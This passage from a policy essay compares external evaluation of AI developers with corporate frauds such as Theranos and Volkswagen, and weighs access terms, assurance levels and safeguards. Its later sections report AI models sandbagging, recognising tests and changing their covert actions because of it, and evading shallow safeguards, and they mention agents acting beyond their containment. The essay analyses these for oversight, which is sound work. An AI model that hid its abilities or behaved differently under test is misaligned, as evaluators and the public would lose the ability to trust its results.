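5. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior staff who assess similar risks, including private conversations with employees.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting the fifth condition, if METR's access is as broad as reported, but it falls short of the third. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, which is a far broader category than the letter allows. Under the letter, a developer could still argue that nearly all the figures in such a report would help a competitor, but it would have to explain why each one mattered, because the letter refers to "critical" interests.

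OpenAI meets the second condition better than the fifth. It has given access to four organisations with different skills, but its list of approved employees is hard to reconcile with "candid and direct one-on-one communication". Its ban on publishing results about internal models also goes beyond the redactions in the letter.

Some of the signatories run organisations that might become embedded evaluators, so they had an interest in asking for generous terms but also a reason to accept less if a developer offered it. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in September, and by mid-November Transluce had accepted a pilot that fell short of the letter's terms. This may well have been sensible, since a six-week pilot can lead to better terms and Transluce might have got no access if it had refused. PFM and the DeVos office faced a similar choice when they feared that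 further questions would lose them a place in the deal, though Transluce at least published the terms it had accepted.

### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure an evaluator's results are useful once a developer has agreed to give access. Arguments over who may read Slack can easily obscure the difference between access and evidence. Walgreens executives had access to Theranos's building, but they left with a false belief because they saw a room that Theranos had set up for them. An evaluator with a desk at a developer's office has no evidence until it has examined a record or run a test whose result could have gone against the developer.

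Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Tests are hard to repeat when a developer redacts the data. Because Kidd and colleagues could describe exactly how they had compared Theranos with two other laboratories, critics could argue about the order of the samples. METR's readers can't scrutinize redacted evidence in this way.

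The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that even an evaluator who can see everything may not know how to measure the risk. Cotra writes that developers do not usually make standardised safety claims that could be clearly verified or refuted. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of its good behaviour because it learned in training to pass that test.

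An AI evaluator has a harder task than the team that tested Volkswagen's cars. That team had a legal limit and an instrument that measured the right gas, but there is no agreed limit or instrument for assessing whether a model is safe to use inside a company. Two competent evaluators could therefore read the same records and disagree. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't help them work out who is right. Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the methods exist.

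Access is still necessary, because nobody can develop those methods without seeing how developers train and monitor their models. Evaluators can also check much simpler things, such as whether a monitoring tool was running on a given day or whether a public report matches the private version, and a wrong answer to either question would be informative. METR compared Anthropic's two reports without needing any new science.

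### Government testers and the White House Accord

As a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute has some advantages over a non-profit. It doesn't need money from developers or donors, and it can draw on the expertise of the security services. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run, although a setup error had given them some extra access at the start. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's own rating of their hacking abilities as "Critical".

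The institute built the network and decided what counted as success, so it had more control over this test than Transluce will have over the tests it reviews at OpenAI. It ran the models with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't do. Such a test measures what a model can do, but shows little about how closely a developer watches its own models.

The British government also set up the institute without legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so the institute has depended on developers' consent, as METR does. By contrast, the inspectors who examined Theranos's laboratory could enter without permission and later bar the company from running a laboratory. CARB could refuse to approve Volkswagen's cars until the company gave a satisfactory explanation. A developer that disliked the institute's findings would have good political reasons to keep cooperating, but those are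 weaker than a legal duty.

The US government has asked developers to find their own outside auditors. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

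The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards for their controls are due. Starting early lets auditors learn how a company works while others write the standards. But it also means a company can agree on a narrow scope with its auditor before anyone has said what an adequate audit should cover.

OpenAI has presented its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible. If the pilots do fulfill them, a developer can meet the Accord while giving outside evaluators less access than Altman promised in September.

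## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI evaluation

The table sets the four company cases beside the benchmark disputes. The Nate row rests on allegations that no court has tested.

| Case | Claim | Access refused, or never requested | Evidence offered instead | What exposed the gap | Counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Its own machine could run nearly all common blood tests | An analyser to test freely, and a look at the working laboratory | Reports with drug companies' logos, and staged demonstrations | Former employees, a newspaper and federal inspectors | A summary of a developer's internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat |
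| Nikola | Its first truck worked | A drive, though there is no record that a partner asked for one | A film, an unveiling and well-known partners | Former employees and a short seller | A film of an AI agent doing a task its developer picked |
| Volkswagen | Its diesel cars met the NOx limit | A true account of the software | Passes on the official test | Measurements of the same cars on the road | A model that behaves better when it recognises a test |
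| Nate | AI placed nearly all the orders | The dashboard showing the automation rate | Purchases that went through | A news report, then prosecutors | A result that depended on undisclosed human help |
| Benchmark disputes | A score describes the model on sale | The version that earned the score | Scores from another version, or with more computing | Tests of the released model | Already an AI case |

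### How the claims got past the checkers

In four of these rows, the seller chose the test or decided what to put through it. In the fifth, Volkswagen knew years ahead exactly what the test would be. No other weakness appears in all five cases. The Volkswagen case also shows that a predictable test can by itself cause expert checks to fail, because the American regulators had skilled staff, did not rely on anyone's endorsement and had no deal to lose.

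Companies commonly cited secrecy when refusing access, as Theranos did and Nate allegedly did. A checker can test this excuse by asking what a competitor could do with the information. AI developers have some real secrets, such as a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it works), but they have little reason to hide how many versions they tried before publishing a score.

Fear of losing the deal gave investors a reason not to check the technology, and other people's endorsements made skipping the checks feel safe. The DeVos office worried about upsetting Holmes and was reassured by the Pfizer logo on forged reports. Walgreens worried about losing the deal to CVS and was reassured by the same reports. AI evaluators face a similar pressure even though they aren't competing for shares, because a developer can decline to invite them back.

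People with relevant knowledge often asked good questions early, so a lack of expertise does not fully explain the failures. Kevin Hunter wanted parallel tests before Walgreens signed, a PFM analyst reported that some of Theranos's tests could not be accurate, and a venture fund employee asked how often people had to step in at Nate. None of the three could stop the deal. CARB's engineers also asked good questions, but their agency could withhold approval until Volkswagen explained its results.

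Most of the people who exposed these companies were not responsible for checking them, which seems to be typical. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and concluded that detection depended less on investors, auditors and the SEC than on employees, journalists and industry regulators. Access to information and the prospect of money each made people significantly more likely to speak up. Erika Cheung had access to information, and Hindenburg Research stood to make money.

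### What a collection of failures cannot show

All four companies became well known because people accepted their claims and later regretted it. Cases chosen this way can't show how often due diligence fails or which habits make it fail. Suppose that 60% of investors fear losing the deal, and that this fear doesn't affect how well they check claims. Anyone who studies ten famous frauds will still find the fear in about six of them, and may well blame it. To learn whether the fear matters, they would also need to study deals in which fearful investors caught a false claim.

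Successful checks rarely become public. Pfizer had no reason to announce that it had found a Theranos report unbelievable, and the public learned about it at a trial more than ten years later. Google Ventures' test at a Walgreens became public only because Bill Maris talked about it. There may be hundreds of similar cases in which somebody asked for a better test, did not get it and quietly walked away.

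Some failures also stay hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated what share of corporate frauds come to light by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. These companies faced much closer scrutiny after Andersen collapsed, and about three times as many frauds came to light among them as among other companies. If they were no more dishonest than the others, then only about a third of frauds normally come to light, although some definitions of fraud gave a figure nearer half. The researchers also estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year.

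Those figures concern securities fraud, so they are a poor guide to false claims about technology. They do show that a year in which nobody discovers a fraud is weak evidence that there was none. At those rates, six companies chosen at random would have a 47% chance of including at least one fraud, but only an 18% chance of including one that anyone discovered.

### Where AI evaluation differs

An investor loses money if a product does less than the seller says, but a safety evaluator also has to worry that a model can do more than its results suggest. A developer may want a high score for programming and a low one for hacking, although the two use many of the same skills. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". In 2025 Apollo Research found evidence of this in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Scheming research*, its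 list of assessments.

A blind test is the best defence against an overstated claim, but it does not help when a model deliberately hides an ability. Someone who speaks French can fail a French exam on purpose, however carefully the examiner guards the answers. To rule this out, an evaluator has to try hard to elicit the ability, for instance by training the model further on similar tasks and checking whether its score suddenly jumps. This requires much deeper access to the model than sending it questions does.

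Developers can also overstate their safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledged in a 2025 report on outside assessments that safety training often makes only shallow changes and leaves harmful abilities accessible, and that a safeguard may block a direct request but allow an indirect one. An evaluator therefore has to attack the safeguard, because a demonstration of the model refusing a few requests would look the same whether the safeguard was strong or weak.

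AI evaluators are better off than Theranos's investors in one respect, because millions of people use the product and can check many claims about it themselves, as Llama 4's testers did within days. Together, users are also more likely than an evaluator to run into rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, an evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while ten million users having one conversation each would see it about ten times. But each affected user would see one odd reply, and only the developer could look at all ten together.

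Users can't check how a developer trained a model or what it does inside the company. Apollo Research has proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders would examine saved versions of the model, the tasks and rewards it trained on, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo plans to do some of these assessments itself.

Another difference is that an AI developer can be honest and still wrong. Holmes knew which machines were running her tests, whereas OpenAI did not know that its agents had set up a message board. A signed statement puts pressure on a liar, who risks prosecution, but it does not correct a sincere mistake, which repeating the developer's tests may do. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who repeat these tests find programming errors, biased scoring and results that change with small differences in wording.

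Evaluation is also easier when the developer is honest. Brundage and colleagues compare evaluation to penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its computers and then fixes the weaknesses they find. A developer that wants to know whether its model is dangerous has a reason to help the evaluator. Theranos had no such reason, and an evaluator can't always tell whether a developer has one.

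### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, because working out its situation helps with many other tasks.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as chats and programming sessions. Each model was asked up to five questions about each transcript, including whether the purpose was to get something useful or to evaluate the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

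The researchers report their results as an AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for its Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Stronger models released since then may well do better.

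These models are much less reliable than Volkswagen's software was at telling tests from real use. In a separate comparison, six models judged real programming sessions to be tests about half the time. A model that often suspects real users of testing it might behave well for them too. The measurements also come from asking models directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

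Other researchers have examined models' internal activity instead of questioning the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. The classifier might be detecting differences in writing style, so this doesn't prove that a model draws any conclusion from those differences.

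Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the clearest experiment on this, from a project by Apollo Research and OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers edited the reasoning that o3 writes before it acts. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

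An evaluator who saw only the 13.2% would have underestimated the problem by nearly half. That is a serious error, though far smaller than the difference the West Virginia team found in Volkswagen's cars. Results from other models are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which the same kind of editing had little or no effect on the answers of models whose weights anyone can download, and another in which the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the problem by adding a fixed amount to the result.

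A model can recognise a test without revealing this in its reasoning. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, the model's reasoning mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, according to Apollo Research, but its internal activity suggested unspoken recognition 6.5% of the time.

At least once, an evaluator has declined to assess a model formally, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same episode and explains that the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Declining was more useful to readers than a favourable report with a caveat at the end would have been. Three months later, Apollo Research did assess Meta's Muse Spark, although that model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness the organisation had seen.

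The West Virginia researchers solved this problem for Volkswagen by testing its cars on public roads. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to replay real users' conversations and have the model write new replies. But the developer holds those conversations, so an outside evaluator needs its permission to use them. An evaluator can also use the model for ordinary work through a regular customer account, which requires no permission but covers only the released model.

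The alternative is to interfere with a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic weakened the internal signals linked to being tested in two of its models and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a separate experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging because the researchers already knew how the model behaved outside tests, so they could check the result. Apollo Research wants developers that use such methods to let outside evaluators use them too, unless the developers can show that this is unnecessary.

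### The four AI Assurance Levels

Each of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed adds to the access of the one below.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
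| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, safety documents and interviews with staff | Negligence, favourable results picked from many, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large training runs that nobody disclosed | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools or involves several parties |
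| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, checks on hardware and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues give rough costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They did not think the top two levels were feasible yet.

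The lower two levels assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 it gathers its own evidence but looks at only part of the company, and has to assume that the rest is similar. Suppose a developer has 100 internal systems, one of them dangerous, and the auditor examines ten at random from the developer's list. The auditor has a 10% chance of picking the dangerous system if the list is complete, but if the developer dishonestly left that system off, the auditor would miss it even after examining all 99 on the list.

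An AAL-3 auditor can catch the omission by checking whether the listed systems account for all the work the developer's chips did. If they don't, something is missing from the list. Similarly, an investor could have compared Nate's payroll with its number of orders. AAL-4 allows for the possibility that the company falsified the computing records too.

### The Theranos and Nikola checks on this scale

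Brundage and colleagues designed the scale for the safety and security of AI companies, so placing the older checks on it is only an exercise. The exercise does show how little some of the checkers had to work with.

The Johns Hopkins review falls below AAL-1. The reviewers spent about four hours with Theranos and read its data but ran no tests of their own, which even an AAL-1 auditor does. PFM came closer to AAL-1, with two months of work, outside experts and one unannounced blood test. But a single sample hardly amounts to a set of tests, and PFM got most of its answers from Holmes and Balwani.

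Walgreens spent three years evaluating Theranos, as long as an AAL-3 audit takes, but had less access than AAL-1 requires. Extra time can't make up for missing access, so it makes sense to grade a check by its weakest part. The four checks Hunter proposed in 2010 would together have reached roughly AAL-2.

As defined, AAL-2 cannot rule out the kind of deception Theranos practised, but Hunter's checks would probably have exposed it, since Theranos could not have hidden for long that most of its tests ran on other companies' machines. An audit well below the level needed to rule out such deception may still catch a clumsy fraud.

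The federal inspectors had powers similar to AAL-3 over Theranos's laboratory, and they arrived unannounced, as an AAL-4 team might. But AAL-3 covers the whole company, and the inspectors had no reason to look at what Holmes had told investors.

Steve Girsky's experts examined whether Nikola could build a hydrogen truck. However good their work was, it did not test Milton's claims about what the company had already built, so as a check on those claims it falls below AAL-1. GM's review is impossible to place on the scale because GM never explained what it had examined. Hindenburg Research does not fit on the scale because it caught deliberate deception with help from insiders but no access from the company.

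### Safeguards and what they cost

Each failure in these cases suggests a safeguard, and each safeguard costs somebody money, time or secrecy.

| What went wrong | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The seller chose the test | The evaluator chooses it and keeps it private | Writing new tests, and sometimes buying sensitive material |
| The tested product differed from the one on sale | The evaluator confirms that the two match | Repeated checks whenever the developer changes the model |
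| Secrecy justified a refusal | Secure review at the developer's premises | Equipment, vetting and staff time |
| People relied on endorsements | Evaluators publish the limits of their access | Awkward disclosures for both sides |
| Checkers feared losing the deal | Payment does not depend on the findings | Somebody else may have to pay |
| Doubters had no power | Insiders have protection and someone to tell | Looking into reports that turn out to be wrong |

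The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that check a developer's own work from those in which outsiders use their own methods. Checking the developer's work can reveal mistakes, but only the second kind takes the choice of test away from the developer. The Forum objects that outsiders' methods vary in quality and that few people have the right skills. Evaluators can partly answer these objections by recording their questions and pass marks before they see any results, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, so that others can judge the method and nobody can change it afterwards.

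Good tests can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that testing responsibly whether a model could exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The test also loses its value if the developer sees it and trains on it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators therefore need privacy as much as developers do. One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can run the test on the model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

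To check that the tested model is the same as the public one, an evaluator can send both the same prompts and compare how often each gives particular answers. This doesn't require access to the weights, so it exposes few secrets, and it would quickly have distinguished the two versions of Llama 4. The comparison is less useful when the developer keeps the same model but changes the instructions, filters or tools around it, as developers often do. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically after any important change, which would require constant monitoring.

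Developers' strongest objection to giving evaluators deep access is the risk of theft. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to prove that they can protect information before they receive it, and to receive only the minimum they need. The concern is reasonable, since Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research from at least two leading AI companies. But companies considering a merger handle the same problem by letting a small, separate team read the other side's secrets in a "clean room". An AI evaluator could similarly work at the developer's offices, on the developer's own computers, and take nothing away.

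Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in a paper on the security of outside evaluations, preferred on-site review but considered it unfeasible at the time. The following summer, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The visit was short, but it shows that a developer can arrange on-site review when it wants to.

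When evaluation takes place on site, the developer can watch what the evaluator does. Brundage and colleagues want the testing environment to prevent this. The evaluator should also be able to ask for records that were not prepared for the visit.

Evaluators should publish the limits of their access, because readers of an endorsement need to know what the endorser saw. *Audit Cards* (2025), which drew on 28 earlier works, proposes that every evaluation report state who did the work, what it covered, which methods and resources the evaluators had, what protected the process from interference and who reviewed the result. This takes little effort, and some evaluators already do much of it. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, follows a published standard and has released its own reports separately from the developer's.

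Developers may fear that readers will treat each listed refusal as a fault. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. That would be fair only if honest developers had a safe way to grant access, such as a secure on-site review.

A rule that an evaluator's fees can't depend on its results is easy to write but solves only part of the problem, because the evaluator may still hope for another contract. In other industries, auditors start to worry about their independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from six AI developers would get about 17% from each, so it would need other clients or outside funding to get below either threshold.

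Outside funding would not remove evaluators' fear of losing access. Aran and Geslevich Packin describe a similar problem in venture capital, where compulsory checks might send founders to other funders who ask fewer questions. A developer can likewise look for a less demanding evaluator. This would be harder if every evaluator insisted on the same terms, and harder still if the developer had a legal duty. Developers would lose some freedom to decide when an assessment happens and how deep it goes, which the Frontier Model Forum would like them to keep.

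At Theranos and Volkswagen, employees knew the truth years before any outsider. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for employees' reports and rewards for exposing concealment, and Dyck and colleagues' finding about money suggests that rewards would work. Rewards would also attract some weak or malicious claims, which somebody would have to investigate. Developers may reasonably worry that employees will reveal trade secrets, but a report to an evaluator or regulator already bound to keep those secrets confidential is less risky than a report to a newspaper.

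The channel also has to lead to someone who will act. An early complaint about Theranos apparently reached the federal regulator long before the inspection that found the problems.
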